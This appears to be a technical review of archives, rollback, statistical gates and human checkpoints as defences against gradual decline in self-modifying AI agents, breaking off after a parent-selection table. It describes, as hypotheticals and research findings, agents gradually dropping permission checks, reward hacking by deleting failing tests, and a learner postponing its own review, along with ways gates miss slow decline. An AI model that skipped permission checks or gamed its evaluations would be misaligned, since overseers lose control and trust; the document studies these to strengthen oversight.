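# Archives, rollback and human checkpoints as defences against cumulative degradation in self-modifying AI

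## Self-modifying agents and the three safeguards

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it take actions such as reading files, running commands, searching the web and calling other programs. A *self-modifying agent* also changes parts of itself and passes the changes on to its next version. Developers build such agents because a fixed agent repeats its mistakes, while one that can record what went wrong or repair a failed tool may do better next time. But a fault in one version can also pass to every version built on it, and small faults can accumulate over many rounds. Three obvious defences are to keep earlier versions, return to one when a later version turns out worse, and pause the process until a person has reviewed it.

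### How one version becomes the next

Almost any part of an agent can change. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, divide an agent into the model, whose behaviour depends on numerical weights set by training, and the scaffold around it. The scaffold holds the prompts (standing instructions in ordinary language), the memory, the tools and the control logic that decides what runs when. They define a skill as any change to itself that the agent stores and reuses, regardless of where it is stored. Scaffold edits are usually quick and easy to undo, while retraining the weights takes longer and affects the model's behaviour globally. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, describe the same pattern in agents that write software. Deeper changes affect more later decisions, and are harder to reverse or to identify as the cause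 of a behaviour. They also distinguish repairing a customer's program, which is ordinary work, from rewriting the tool the agent uses for repairs, which is self-modification.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) breaks self-modification into four steps and illustrates them with a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent diagnoses the habit from its own records. It proposes a new line in its instructions requiring it to run the tests before submitting. It then tries the changed version on coding tasks not used in the diagnosis. If the results are good enough, the new line stays, and later versions build on it.

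The *parent* is the version before a change, and the *child* is the version after it. A *gate* is a test that a change must pass before it takes effect, and a program or a person can run it. The *incumbent* is the version now in use, and it stays in use if a child fails a gate. The *founder* is the first version, which people wrote or checked, and a *lineage* is the chain of versions from the founder to any later version.

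Often the agent proposes its own changes, though some designs use a separate model. Each change is usually judged by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring. People choose the tasks and the pass mark, but may never look at an individual change. Zhou and colleagues classified 108 methods by the evidence they use to update an agent. Of these, 99 used the results of running code, such as passed and failed tests, and 5 used human judgments. Any effect of a change that the tests don't measure may well go unexamined.

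### Two ways to get worse

*Cumulative degradation* is decline that builds up along a lineage, typically through changes that each looked acceptable when made. It takes two forms, and a method that detects one may fail to detect the other.

*Capability regression* is a loss of ability at tasks the agent could do before. The clearest example is a coding agent that damages its own file editor. Agents do modify this part of themselves, and most of the agent updates listed in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) concern file editing. Suppose one such update miscounts lines, so that every edit lands one line too low. The modified agent can still read code and reason about it, but nearly every patch it writes is broken, and it would need the same editor to repair the fault. The problem would be easy to notice, because the agent would do very badly in its first round of tests.

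Most regression is less dramatic. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) examined the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. On a benchmark of real software bugs, 49% of the agent's attempts to modify itself produced a working agent. Among those working agents, a typical edit fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6 that the parent could solve, so the total rose by only about one. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because each agent was tested only once. Still, a rising total can hide a good deal of regression, which only a task-by-task comparison would reveal.

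*Objective drift* is a gradual change in what the agent's behaviour aims at, or in which limits it respects, with or without any loss of ability. For example, a coding agent might be required to ask permission before it deletes files or contacts outside servers. Asking takes time, and a task may fail because nobody replies. Each edit that stops the agent asking one kind of question therefore tends to raise its score a little, though no single edit abandons the rule.

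Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, describe one way this can happen. Success on a task is evidence that a change is useful, but it does not justify applying the change more widely. If the process keeps selecting for local success, changes can spread beyond the conditions that made them safe. In their analysis, this can happen without any harmful input from outside, because legitimate information becomes unsafe when its scope or authority widens. For example, a person might approve deleting one temporary folder, and the agent might store that approval in memory and wrongly apply it to every folder. Chen and colleagues present this as a possible mechanism and do not assume that usefulness and safety must conflict.

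Drift also differs from *objective hacking* (or reward hacking), which means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. An agent that deletes a failing test in order to pass is hacking, whereas one that fixes the bug properly but no longer asks before touching the live database has drifted, even though its score is accurate. Better benchmarks may therefore not solve the whole problem, since even a flawless benchmark of bug fixing might not test whether the agent asks permission.

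### Six versions and three safeguards

The table shows an invented lineage of six versions. The ability score is the number of tasks solved out of 100. The last column shows how many the agent skips of every 100 permission checks the founder would have made.

| Version | What the edit changed | Ability score | Checks skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (founder) | People wrote and checked it | 40 | 0 |
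| 2 | Asks only once per session about a repeated command | 46 | 2 |
| 3 | Treats a list of "routine" commands as approved | 51 | 5 |
| 4 | Carries approvals over from one session to the next | 55 | 9 |
| 5 | Bundles several actions into one question | 58 | 15 |
| 6 | Goes ahead if nobody answers within 30 seconds | 62 | 24 |

The operators see the ability score, but nobody measures the last column. Version 3's other child, the one with the broken file editor, scored 4.

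An *archive* stores earlier versions with their scores, so that people or the search program can run or modify them again. Version 1 stays available, and if progress stalls at version 6, the search can return to version 3 and try another direction. This works only if the archive holds *snapshots*, which are complete saved copies of each version, rather than just a list of changes. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an edit that sets a timeout to 60 seconds, after which nothing in the setting shows that the old value was 30. In the paper's experiment, a language model attempted 600 modification tasks, each time writing a change and a procedure for undoing it. In 281 cases, the change improved the agent and the procedure passed a test of restoring the earlier state. In another 197, the change improved the agent but the procedure failed that test.

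A complete copy avoids that trouble for everything it includes, but people may leave out parts of the agent, such as its memory. The system in *ChronoMem* (2026) keeps a running log of events plus snapshots of the agent's whole memory, which takes extra storage but makes restoration fast. The copy must also match what actually ran. *AgentEvolver* (2026) describes a candidate version that was sent back because the intended change to its prompt had not taken effect correctly. Testing the text of the new prompt would not have shown how the running agent behaved.

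Even a perfect archive only stores versions of the agent. If it records only their ability scores, the founder ranks last of the six entries, even though it is the only one that never skips a check.

*Rollback* means putting an earlier version back into use. It needs a trigger and a sound version to return to. Suppose the child with the broken editor somehow gets into use. The score drops from 51 to 4, which immediately triggers a rule such as "go back if the score falls by more than five", and the score also makes version 3 the obvious target.

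In the permission-check example, the score provides neither. It never falls between version 1 and version 6, so the rule is never triggered. Suppose version 6 then deletes a customer's backup and someone stops it by hand. Restoring version 5, the natural choice, would bring back an agent that still skips 15 checks in 100. Version 2 skips only 2, but returning to it would give up 16 points of ability. To make an informed choice, the operators would need the rate of skipped checks, which they never measured, and an archive that goes back far enough. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), which recommends versioning and rollback, notes that the consequences of an update may become apparent only in later tasks. By then, several more versions may have been built on it.

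Rolling back the agent does not restore the deleted backup. In the design that *L3M* (2026) describes, rewinding an agent restores the files in its undo journal but cannot recall a web request or anything else that has already left the machine. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, makes the same point about outside effects and lists what a full recovery package may have to contain: the old configuration, matching versions of tools and interfaces, routing settings, information on whether stored memory still fits the old format, and any steps needed to convert it. Lonkar also recommends that each trial deployment have an explicit stop condition and an explicit authority to stop it. Lonkar has not tried these design recommendations on a real agent, but most of them seem necessary for a rollback.

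A *human checkpoint* is a point at which the process waits until a person has reviewed the changes and approved going on. It needs a reviewer who can see the fault. Such a reviewer can object to a change even when it lowers no score, which a rule based on scores cannot do. Someone who reads the edit behind version 6, "go ahead if nobody answers", will probably object. The fault in the edit behind version 4 is harder to see, because the edit may be a few lines that save approvals to a file, with a description such as "reduces redundant prompts" and a higher score beside it. A reviewer who gets only the description and the score has no more information than the automatic gate had. Pu and colleagues therefore ask that reviewers be able to establish what the agent proposed, why the change passed and what the system actually incorporated, and that changes remain traceable across later versions.

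The version that the reviewer or gate compares the child with also matters. Suppose someone starts counting skipped checks, and the rule allows a child up to 10 more than the version it is compared with. If the reviewer compares each child with its parent, the increases are 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9, and every child passes. Over five steps, the rule would allow a total increase of up to 50. If the reviewer always compares the child with the founder, version 5 fails.

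Lonkar proves the general result. Let the comparison version, or reference, be replaced $K$ times, with a permitted loss of $\rho_k$ at each replacement, and let $\epsilon_K$ be the loss permitted against the current reference. Then, provided the individual tests have not erred,

$$\text{total loss since the first reference} \;\le\; \epsilon_K + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \rho_k .$$

The bound grows with every replacement, and it holds only while the measure and the mix of tasks stay the same. Lonkar proposes comparing new gains with the current version but protected properties with a fixed reference, and requiring a separate test before replacing that reference. This seems right, but it covers only the properties that somebody thought to protect.

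### Where the ideas come from

Archives come from evolutionary search, where inferior variants are kept because one of them may lead to something better. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied that idea to coding agents. Snapshots and rollback are standard in software version control. In machine learning, Ren and colleagues, who include Jürgen Schmidhuber, trace rollback to his 1990s work on an algorithm that let a learning system undo its own modifications by backtracking. They also describe an early form of human checkpoint in EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s that rewrote its own rules of thumb and depended heavily on its user to prune unproductive drift by hand. The concern behind all three safeguards comes from population genetics, where the build-up of harmful mutations in populations that reproduce asexually is called Muller's ratchet.

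Two questions remain to be answered from the evidence. The first is whether the safeguards stop only sudden losses, such as the broken editor, or also slow changes like the one in the last column of the table. The second is how much they reduce *search efficiency*, the amount of improvement a run finds for a given amount of computing, time and human attention. Going back from version 6 to version 2 loses 16 points of ability, some of which may have had nothing to do with skipped checks, and if a reviewer reads every edit, the search can go no faster than the reviewer.

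## Theory: why gradual decline is harder to catch than collapse

### Muller's ratchet and mutational meltdown

In 1964 the geneticist Hermann Muller pointed out that a population without sexual reproduction has trouble getting rid of harmful mutations. Offspring inherit all their parent's mutations and sometimes acquire new ones. As long as some individuals carry no harmful mutations, the population can regrow from them. But there may be only a few, and sooner or later, by chance, none of them will leave a mutation-free offspring. The best remaining individuals then carry one harmful mutation each, and in time they are lost the same way. Joseph Felsenstein named the process Muller's ratchet in 1974, because a ratchet turns in only one direction.

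The speed of the ratchet depends largely on how many mutation-free individuals there are. John Haigh's theory of 1978, which Baake and Gabriel, in *Biological evolution through mutation, selection, and drift*, review along with later work, gives their expected number as

$$n_0 = N e^{-U/s}.$$

Here $n_0$ is the number of individuals free of harmful mutations, $N$ is the size of the population, and $e$ is about 2.718. $U$ is the average number of new harmful mutations per individual in each generation, and $s$ is the strength of selection against one mutation, the fraction of expected offspring an individual loses for each mutation it carries. The formula assumes that $N$ stays constant, that mutations never reverse, and that selection removes old mutations about as fast as new ones arise.

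In a population of 1,000 with $U=0.1$, roughly one newborn in ten has a new harmful mutation. If each mutation reduces an individual's offspring by 10% ($s=0.1$), then $U/s=1$ and about 368 individuals are free of mutations. Losing all of them in one generation is practically impossible. If each mutation reduces offspring by only 2% ($s=0.02$), then $U/s=5$ and about 7 individuals are mutation-free, so a run of bad luck can easily wipe them out. At $s=0.01$ the formula gives 0.05 of an individual, so the mutation-free class disappears almost at once.

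The faults that accumulate are those with small effects. Selection removes a serious fault quickly because its carriers do badly, but carriers of a slight fault do nearly as well as those without it. Extremely slight faults accumulate fastest but matter least, so the dangerous faults are those just small enough to escape selection but large enough to do harm as they accumulate.

The formula holds $N$ fixed, which is optimistic. If accumulated mutations leave too few surviving offspring to replace the parents, the population shrinks and $n_0$ shrinks with it. In the example with $s=0.02$, a fall from 1,000 to 100 individuals reduces the expected number of mutation-free individuals from 7 to 0.7. The ratchet then turns faster, which shrinks the population further until the population dies out. Biologists call this *mutational meltdown*.

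For a self-modifying agent, $N$ corresponds to the number of versions under development in parallel, $U$ to the number of small faults an average edit introduces, and $s$ to how much one fault lowers a version's chance of becoming a parent. A design that keeps only the incumbent has $N=1$, and its ratchet turns whenever a slightly faulty child replaces a sound parent. The analogy is loose, since an agent's edits aren't random and it can sometimes find and repair its own faults. A possible counterpart to meltdown is a fault in the tools the agent uses to edit itself, like the miscounting file editor, which would raise $U$ for every later version.

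An archive makes the ratchet reversible. A stored snapshot doesn't have to compete or reproduce, so the best ancestor cannot be lost by chance. But in Muller's setting nobody has to pick out the best individuals, because they leave more offspring. With an archive, a program or a person must establish that version 1 is better than version 40, and the faults that separate them have effects that are hard to measure.

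A related limit applies even to very large populations. If copying introduces too many errors, selection cannot maintain even the best design. Biologists call the mutation rate above which this happens the *error threshold*. *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines* (Musso and Feverati, 2011) reports one in simulated evolution of Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape. In each of 50,000 generations, the 300 machines in a population met in pairs, and the one that did its task better left two copies while the other left none. The best machines can therefore keep up their numbers only if at least half of their copies escape damage, which becomes less likely the more working instructions a machine has.

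Musso and Feverati derive the maximum number of working instructions that selection can maintain at a given mutation rate. The maximum is about 635 when each entry in an instruction mutates with probability 0.00036, but only about 31 when the probability is 0.00735. The simulated populations evolved towards these limits, and improvement soon levelled off when new code and mutations both came quickly. An archive would have helped them by copying code without error, but it would not have made the next edit any more likely to be sound.

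### Bacteria with frozen ancestors

Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is the closest thing biology has to an agent archive. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* describes how researchers started 12 populations from one ancestral strain in 1988 and have moved 1% of each into fresh medium every day. The bacteria go through about 6.6 generations a day. Every 500 generations, or 75 days, the researchers freeze samples at −80°C, and the bacteria revive when thawed, according to Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*. Researchers can therefore revive the founder and a long series of its descendants.

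To measure fitness, researchers mix an evolved population with its ancestor in equal proportions and let them compete for the same food. A harmless genetic marker makes one population form red colonies and the other white, so they can count each before and after the competition. Fitness is the evolved population's growth rate divided by the ancestor's.

Even in this carefully controlled setting, detecting small changes took a great deal of measurement. By generation 40,000 the populations were so much fitter than their ancestor that competing them against it gave imprecise results, so Lenski and colleagues used a strain from generation 40,000 as the common competitor. They ran more than 1,100 contests on nine of the populations and found that average fitness rose by 5.1% over the next 20,000 generations. But even with about 40 contests per sample, three of the nine populations showed a statistically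 clear gain in only one of the two 10,000-generation halves.

Changing the competitor also required assuming that one can work out how C would do against A from the results of C against B and B against A. Lenski and colleagues checked this assumption against earlier contests with the ancestor and found a correlation of 0.82 between predicted and measured fitness. Their check resembles the separate test that Lonkar asks for before anyone replaces a reference version.

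The bacteria in the experiment live on glucose at a constant temperature, so selection doesn't directly reward the ability to use other foods or survive other conditions. These abilities are like the column that nobody measured in the permission-check example. Over the first 2,000 generations, the populations still gained fitness in other environments more often than they lost it, according to *The Origins of Specialization*. Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, found that in later generations the bacteria had become more specialised in the nutrients they could use. *Increased susceptibility to repeated freeze-thaw cycles in Escherichia coli following long-term evolution* reports that the bacteria also became worse at surviving repeated freezing and thawing over 20,000 generations, even as their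 fitness rose by about 70%.

A population can lose an unmeasured ability because selection favours the loss or because neutral mutations accumulate. Bagnoli (2008), in *Evolutionary models for simple biosystems*, gives the example of birds on islands without predators, which tend to lose the ability to fly because a flightless bird can put more energy into eggs. Selection likewise favours the loss of permission checks when they slow an agent down. Leiby and Marx attribute most of the bacteria's specialisation to the accumulation of neutral mutations, which neither helped nor harmed growth on glucose. Similarly, a later edit could break an agent's rarely used safety routine without anyone noticing, even if keeping the routine would not have lowered the agent's score.

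Four of the 12 populations also developed defects in DNA repair, which raised their mutation rates. Lenski and colleagues report that the measured fitness of populations with high mutation rates rose faster, even though they had lost a protection against copying errors.

A higher score against the ancestor also does not mean that the bacteria do better in general, because the contest measures only success in competition. *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved populations yield fewer cells than the ancestor when the two grow in separate flasks. Because the ancestors are alive in the freezer, researchers can go back and apply a test that nobody had thought of in 1988. This is perhaps the best argument for storing complete snapshots of an agent instead of a record of old scores.

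### How small a loss a test can detect

Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks and succeeds at half of them. On another 200 tasks of the same kind, its score would probably differ a little by luck. The usual measure of this luck is the standard error, and for the difference between two such scores it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{200}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{200}}=0.05,$$

or 5 percentage points. Now suppose the operators go back to the earlier version whenever a new one scores at least 10 points lower. The table gives the chance that a single comparison triggers this rule, using the normal approximation and fresh scores for both versions.

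| What has happened | New version compared with its parent | New version compared with the founder |
|---|---|---|
| No change in ability | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| First edit causes a 20-point collapse | 98% | 98% |
| Loss of 1 point a generation, after 1 generation | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| The same, after 5 generations | 3.6% | 16% |
| The same, after 10 generations | 3.6% | 50% |
| The same, after 20 generations | 3.6% | 98% |

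Either comparison catches the collapse almost every time. They differ greatly on the slow decline, for the same reason as with the skipped permission checks. After 20 generations the agent has lost as much ability as in the collapse, but comparing it with its parent is still barely more likely to trigger the rule than noise is.

Repeating the parent comparison every generation helps only a little. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one reversal in 20 generations is about 52% for the declining lineage and about 37% for one that isn't declining, so operators learn little from a reversal. A reversal also recovers little, since going back one version restores only one point.

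Comparing an agent only with its founder doesn't protect its gains. If the agent has climbed from the founder's 50 to 70, it can lose 29 points and its true score will still be less than 10 below the founder's. A second, more recent reference would cover that case, provided the founder stays in use as well.

A larger test reduces the noise, but slowly. To make a one-point difference equal to two standard errors, the operators would have to run 20,000 tasks on each version instead of 200. Giving both versions the same tasks helps somewhat, because they will get the same result on many of them. In He's analysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a typical edit changed the outcome on about 13 of 58 tasks, or 22%. At that rate, the standard error for 200 shared tasks falls from 5 points to about 3.3, which is still far too large to detect a one-point difference.

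Neither comparison helps with a trait that the tests omit, such as the skipped permission checks. Adding the trait to the tests works for common behaviour, but rare behaviour is harder to catch. If an agent oversteps a limit in one task out of 1,000, a test of 200 tasks has only an 18% chance of containing even one instance.

### The price of testing often

If the comparisons were independent, the 10-point parent rule would produce about 1.8 false reversals on average over 80 generations with no real change. Each would discard a sound version, and someone might spend time looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

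Frequent testing also inflates the best score. Suppose an archive holds 80 versions of equal ability, each scored separately on 200 tasks. The highest score will be about 8.6 points above the true value because it is the luckiest of 80. If the operators use that score as their reference, an equally good new version has about a one in three chance of scoring at least 10 points lower and looking like a serious regression. They can avoid this by retesting the top-scoring version on fresh tasks before relying on its score.

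Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, measured how often a simple gate accepts changes that scored well only by chance. They let agents modify their own prompts, memory and workflow for 30 rounds, on three benchmarks with two language models, and used 200 examples to decide which changes to keep. A "greedy" gate accepted any change that scored higher than the current version. On 300 separate examples, about 46% of the accepted changes brought no improvement, though some of that figure must reflect noise in the second test. The damage was also smaller than the percentage suggests, since agents with the greedy gate still finished about 24 points better than they started, but along the way they fell by as much as 5 points from an earlier peak on average.

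One way to detect slow decline without acting on every unlucky score is a *cumulative-sum test*, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection. Instead of judging each score separately, the operators keep a running total of shortfalls:

$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+m-x_t-k).$$

Here $C_t$ is the running total after version $t$, starting from zero, $m$ is the score the agent should reach, $x_t$ is the score of version $t$, and $k$ is a small allowance for noise. The total soon falls back after an isolated bad score, but a persistent shortfall keeps adding to it until it passes an alarm level.

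Let $m$ be the founder's score of 50, measured precisely, with an allowance of 2 points and an alarm level of 18. Without noise, the total for the lineage that loses one point a generation would be 0, 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, raising the alarm at the eighth generation. Noise moves this a few generations either way. With no decline, a standard approximation gives one false alarm in about 1,800 generations, compared with one in 44 for the parent rule. This large improvement takes very little extra work, but it requires a fixed target and can't detect decline in traits the score doesn't measure.

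Under the reversal rule, a child stays unless it looks clearly worse, which lets small losses through. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead requires evidence that a child is better before it replaces the incumbent. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The 2025 version replaces the proof with a statistical test and spreads one *error budget* over the whole run.

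The budget, $\delta$, is the highest acceptable chance of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement. Test number $k$ may use only a share of it, for example

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

With $\delta=5\%$, the first test may wrongly accept a useless change with probability at most 2.5%, the second with probability at most 0.83%, and the tenth with probability at most 0.045%. These limits never add up to more than 5%, however many tests there are, so the chance of any wrong acceptance in the run is also at most 5%. The guarantee needs valid evidence for each test, collected after the candidate has been fixed, and an evaluator that the agent cannot change. If the objective also stays the same, there is at least a 95% chance that the agent's true performance on it never falls from one version to the next. The guarantee therefore covers slow decline in the measured ability, even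 though each version is compared only with its parent.

Providing the guarantee can take many more evaluations and mean rejecting real improvements. In one experiment, a program repeatedly adjusted the settings of a method for calculating integrals. A quick screening test led to at least one non-improving change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs, while the full procedure made no such error. The full procedure raised final success from 75.8% to 77.7%, but used about 8.9 times as many evaluations. Testing every change at the ordinary 5% level, with no shared error budget, did just as well with slightly fewer evaluations. Wu and colleagues also calculated that, in a simulated setting, their test would accept a modest real improvement 29% of the time at the 5% level, but under 5% of the time at the level left for the tenth test.

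Gao and colleagues tried two gates of this kind with their 200 examples. One never accepted a change, and the other accepted three across all its runs. A gate that accepts nothing prevents decline but leaves hardly any reason to run the search.

The paper's own method, TRUST, limits the expected proportion of bad changes among the accepted ones, rather than the chance of a single error. About 3% of the changes it accepted brought no improvement, and its average final gain was 24.8 points, slightly above the greedy gate's. It accepted only about 14% of the real improvements, compared with about half for the greedy gate. In the main experiments, the guarantee counted a change as bad only if it lost at least 10 points, so the proof doesn't rule out gradual decline through a series of one-point losses. In practice, TRUST let almost no decline through in 30 rounds.

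Researchers who study medical software call this problem *bio-creep*. A regulator may approve each update because it is not much worse than the last, and the product gradually deteriorates. Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon simulated such approvals in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). Bio-creep occurred regularly under policies without error-rate guarantees. Policies with these guarantees controlled it and still approved most of the useful updates they would have approved without them. But according to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), these error controls assume that the data come from one unchanging distribution. An agent whose users bring it new kinds of work would break that assumption.

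### A guard that replays old cases

In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a system that combines a gate for individual changes with a check for accumulated decline. When the agent does badly, it can write itself a new rule in ordinary language. Where possible, the gate then replays up to three earlier failures and up to two cases in which something had worked. It keeps the rule if the failure's score rises by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and no score falls by that much.

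The replays rejected 383 proposed rules. Of these, 211 fixed the original failure but damaged something that previously worked. A gate that tested only the original failure would have accepted all 211. The true number of harmful side effects is probably higher, because two protected cases are a very small sample.

Rules that are harmless individually may still interfere with each other, so a second mechanism, the *regression guard*, tests all the active rules together. It replays every stored case under these rules and compares each score with the one recorded when the system first captured that case. The reference for each case is therefore fixed. It is the agent as it was at capture, not the parent or, in general, the founder. The set of rules fails if any case has fallen by 0.05 or more on any measure, even if other scores have improved. A loss of 0.01 per update on one case would trigger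 the guard after about five updates.

Tayebati and colleagues state three limits. The guard covers only the properties that the system scores. In their experiments, these all concerned task performance, although operators could add permission or safety signals. The guard can detect a regression only if some stored case exercises the affected behaviour. It also depends on the evaluator, in this case largely a language model, which makes errors. In 14% of the explanations sampled during development, the evaluator wrongly treated the agent's use of the system's own harmless tools as a fault. Better instructions reduced that to 0.17%.

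In one experiment, the guard failed to catch a slow decline. An agent running on the model GPT-5.6 Luna was compared with an identical agent that could not write rules on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps. The rule-writing agent led by 0.017 in the first quarter of the run but trailed by 0.016 in the last. Over the same period, its collection grew from 13 active rules to 70, and each rule had passed the gate.

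Tayebati and colleagues explain why the guard could not have caught this decline. It replayed only cases that the system had stored after a failure, but the decline was spread across the full stream of tasks. The average loss was also smaller than the 0.05 that counted as a regression in any one case. If the decline came from the agent having too many rules to search through, replaying an old case might not recreate it.

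The evidence for this decline is suggestive but limited, because it comes from one run and five measured configurations, three of which showed the opposite trend. The explanation is still convincing, since a threshold applied to each case separately will always miss a small loss spread over many cases. Also tracking the average over the whole collection with a cumulative sum would probably help.

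### What no automatic gate can guarantee

Better statistics can reduce the errors described so far, but they can't make a gate perfect in every case. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) call a gate reliable if it never accepts a change that isn't a real improvement, and non-conservative if it never rejects one that is. They prove that no program that always finishes with an answer can be both for every possible agent and change.

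The proof constructs a change that makes the gate's decision wrong. Suppose a perfect gate exists, and an agent outputs 0 on some task where the right answer is 1. A new version of the agent first runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate accepts the new version, it has accepted a change that is no better than the original. If the gate rejects it, the new version gives the right answer, so the gate has turned down a real improvement. Either way, the gate isn't perfect. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to itself in this way.

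A similar construction also defeats a gate that searches a list of proposals for one improvement instead of judging each proposal. A gate that flips coins and errs at most a third of the time cannot exist either, because an ordinary program could calculate its acceptance probabilities and use them to judge every proposal correctly. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the change it misjudges harder to find, but that change still exists.

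No gate can be both perfectly reliable and never too conservative. Either property is easy to achieve alone, the first by rejecting every change and the second by accepting every change. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is reliable because it requires a proof of improvement, but Moser and colleagues show that a gate of this kind must miss infinitely many real improvements.

The theorem should not worry developers too much by itself. It is about the worst case, and Moser and colleagues acknowledge that for a gate that evaluates individual changes, it is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, a standard result about what programs can determine about other programs. It also assumes no limit on how long an agent may run. They prove that a perfect gate is possible if the number of proposals is fixed and there are time limits on generating each proposal and on each test run. The gate can then try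 every proposal. The trick from the proof no longer works because a version that tries to run the gate inside itself runs out of time before it can answer.

But this gate is perfect only for the score within the time limit, and Moser and colleagues show that such a score can rise at every step while true ability falls. Suppose there are ten tasks. The founder solves all ten, but too slowly to get credit for any, so its true score is 10 and its measured score is 0. Each update makes the agent fast at one more task and unable to do another. After five updates, it solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five, so its measured score has risen to 5 and its true score has fallen to 5.

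This second result seems more important in practice. The example involves no deception, no noise, and no mistakes by the gate's own standard. The result also doesn't depend on the agent learning from its own output, whereas the information-theoretic argument about closed systems does. Comparing the final version with the founder wouldn't help if both run under the same time limit.

A longer test would reveal the loss immediately. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest using the short test in every round and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger limit. With an archive, operators can also run the longer test on old versions to find where the decline began. The theorems also leave room for human judgment, since a gate that consults a person is not a program in the required sense. How often to consult one depends on what reviewers can catch. It is still an open question how fast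 the decline can grow if the agent adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

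## Experiments on search: what an archive adds and costs

### An early rollback rule

Jürgen Schmidhuber and his colleagues developed a rollback method called the *success-story algorithm* in the 1990s. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a learner that earns reward over a single continuous life and sometimes changes its own policy, the rules by which it chooses actions. Before each change it saves the old settings on a stack, so it must undo changes in reverse order, starting with the latest.

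Every so often the algorithm checks whether the changes have paid off. Let $R(t)$ be the total reward by time $t$, and let $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_k$ be the times of the changes still in force. The changes survive only if reward has come in faster since each one than since the one before:

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} \;<\; \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} \;<\; \dots \;<\; \frac{R(t)-R(t_k)}{t-t_k}.$$

If the last step in this chain fails, the algorithm undoes the latest change and checks again.

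Suppose that at time 100 the total reward is 50. The learner changed itself at time 40, when the total was 15, and again at time 80, when it was 40. Reward per unit of time is 50/100 = 0.50 over the whole life, 35/60 = 0.58 since the first change and 10/20 = 0.50 since the second. Reward has come in more slowly since the second change than since the first, so the algorithm undoes the second. It keeps the first because 0.58 is higher than the lifetime rate of 0.50.

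Each change gets credit for all the reward earned after it, so a change can survive just because it made later changes better. Whether it does depends on when the algorithm checks. Suppose the learner makes a third change at time 100 and then earns 1 unit of reward per unit of time, and the algorithm doesn't check until time 140. The total reward is then 90, and the average rates are 0.64 over the whole life, 0.75 since time 40 and 0.83 since time 80. All three changes survive, including the one that the earlier check would have undone.

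Schmidhuber and colleagues let the learner's own policy decide when to run the check, because they can't know in advance how long a reward will take to arrive. This makes sense for learning, but it has a weakness as a safeguard, because the learner can postpone its own review.

One experiment tested the rule on mazes. The learner searched for short programs that led to a goal, and after each success it made the instructions in the successful program more likely in future searches. Over 40 rounds, it had to find more and harder goals. When the learner carried its experience through all the rounds, the rule cut the total number of search steps from 1.82 million to 873,000. At the end, the learner had 63 modifications in force with the rule, compared with 996 without it. Much of the benefit came from undoing overspecialisation. After solving one goal, the learner was so biased towards that solution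 that it struggled to find the next until the rule undid some of the bias.

So rollback can speed up a search as well as protect it, at least on small problems. But the algorithm keeps only one line of history, whereas an archive keeps every branch. Once the algorithm has undone a change, the learner can't return to that version, even if it turns out to have been a good starting point.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine uses its archive

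The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues starts with one simple coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. A run produces 80 children. For each, the system chooses a parent, has the parent modify itself, tests the child and decides whether to store it.

The choice of parent is a weighted lottery over every stored agent that doesn't already have a perfect score. If agent $i$ solves a fraction $\alpha_i$ of its test tasks and has $n_i$ children that can edit code, its weight and its chance of selection are

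$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}, \qquad p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents that the search has not yet explored much. No weight is zero, so in principle the search can return to any stored agent.

The table applies this formula to the invented lineage of six versions, in which the agent gradually stops asking permission. Each version except the last has one working child. The child with the broken file editor doesn't count.

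| Version | Ability score | Checks skipped per 100 | Chance of being the next parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (founder) | 40 | 0 | 7% |
| 2 | 46 | 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 51 | 5 | 13% |
| 4 | 55 | 9 | 15% |
| 5 | 58 | 15 | 17% |
| 6 | 62 | 24 | 38% |

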